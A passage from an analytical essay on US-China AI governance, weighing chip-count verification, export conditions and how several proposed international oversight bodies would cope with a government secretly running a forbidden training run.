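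Xi's calls for human control fit a shared fear better, but China loses nothing by making them. A country that is behind may also recommend caution to slow the leader. And fear can give a government a reason to race if it thinks its rival will cause the accident anyway. Baker and colleagues recognise that, with some dangers, a state that holds back alone gives up an advantage without becoming much safer.

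Public statements probably cannot settle whether the governments want only to win or would accept mutual restraint if they had assurance about each other. A small concession would be more informative, such as each government letting the other count the chips in one large data centre. A government that wanted only to win would have little reason to accept, unless it hoped to learn something from the visit. One that wanted mutual restraint would gain evidence about its rival without having to stop any training. If both refused even with their secrets carefully protected, it would seem much less likely that they merely lack assurance.

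### How proposed institutions would handle the secret run

Most proposals for an AI oversight body depend mainly on one reason for compliance, and the secret run exposes a different weakness in each. Belfield's International AI Agency relies on coercion, since countries without its certificate could not import advanced chips. That threat may already be weakening against China. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that American licences let China buy, but according to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few while China develops its own. He also thinks Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind. If so, China would still lose something by forgoing better American chips, though at present it cannot gain access to them through good behaviour.

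Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how a buyer used exported chips, the United States might replace some of its blanket bans with conditional sales. American companies would earn more, and a Chinese developer would have a reason to accept inspection. However, the arrangement would need reliable monitoring of chips in a country that might want to cheat.

Plans that reward members would do little to stop the training run. Altman's forum would offer access to frontier models, but a government able to carry out the run could train its own. The certificates that Trager and colleagues propose would not cover the run if it were a military project.

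The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement fits the example best, because it would cap training runs. It relies on reciprocity, so it needs good verification more than the other plans do. Adding members would not remove that need, although other countries might help by sharing intelligence and controlling the chip supply.

A body that relied on perceived legitimacy alone would have trouble stopping a government that had already decided to cheat, but legitimacy could be very useful when the evidence was ambiguous. Suppose inspectors could not explain 4 per cent of the chip-hours in a country with a million chips. That would be enough for the forbidden training run, but broken sensors might also explain the gap. Beijing would assume the worst of American officials if they alone judged the evidence, and Washington would not believe Chinese officials who said nothing was wrong.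 A finding from inspectors whom both governments trusted could prevent a technical fault from restarting the race.

Argentina and Brazil offer a modest precedent, since a joint agency inspects their nuclear plants alongside the IAEA. A similar arrangement for AI might send American and Chinese inspectors to each other's data centres, with staff from other countries recording the findings. This would avoid some of the political objections to larger forums, since Washington rejects global governance and Beijing objects to groups that exclude it. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries, said nobody should form closed, exclusive circles. The precedent is of little use on protecting secrets, however, because Argentina and Brazil had no decisive military advantage to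 gain from stealing each other's files.

In Caixin, Abiri proposes a much smaller next step, in which the American and Chinese governments would discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose such requirements on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors, and the two could compare their requirements in the dialogue. This could improve safety in both countries, and officials would learn how the other side tests its models. But the arrangement would not reveal a model that its developer never intended to release.

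Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could make the September channel usable by deciding which incidents each side must report and how quickly. A reciprocal chip count would be more ambitious, but neither government has publicly proposed one.
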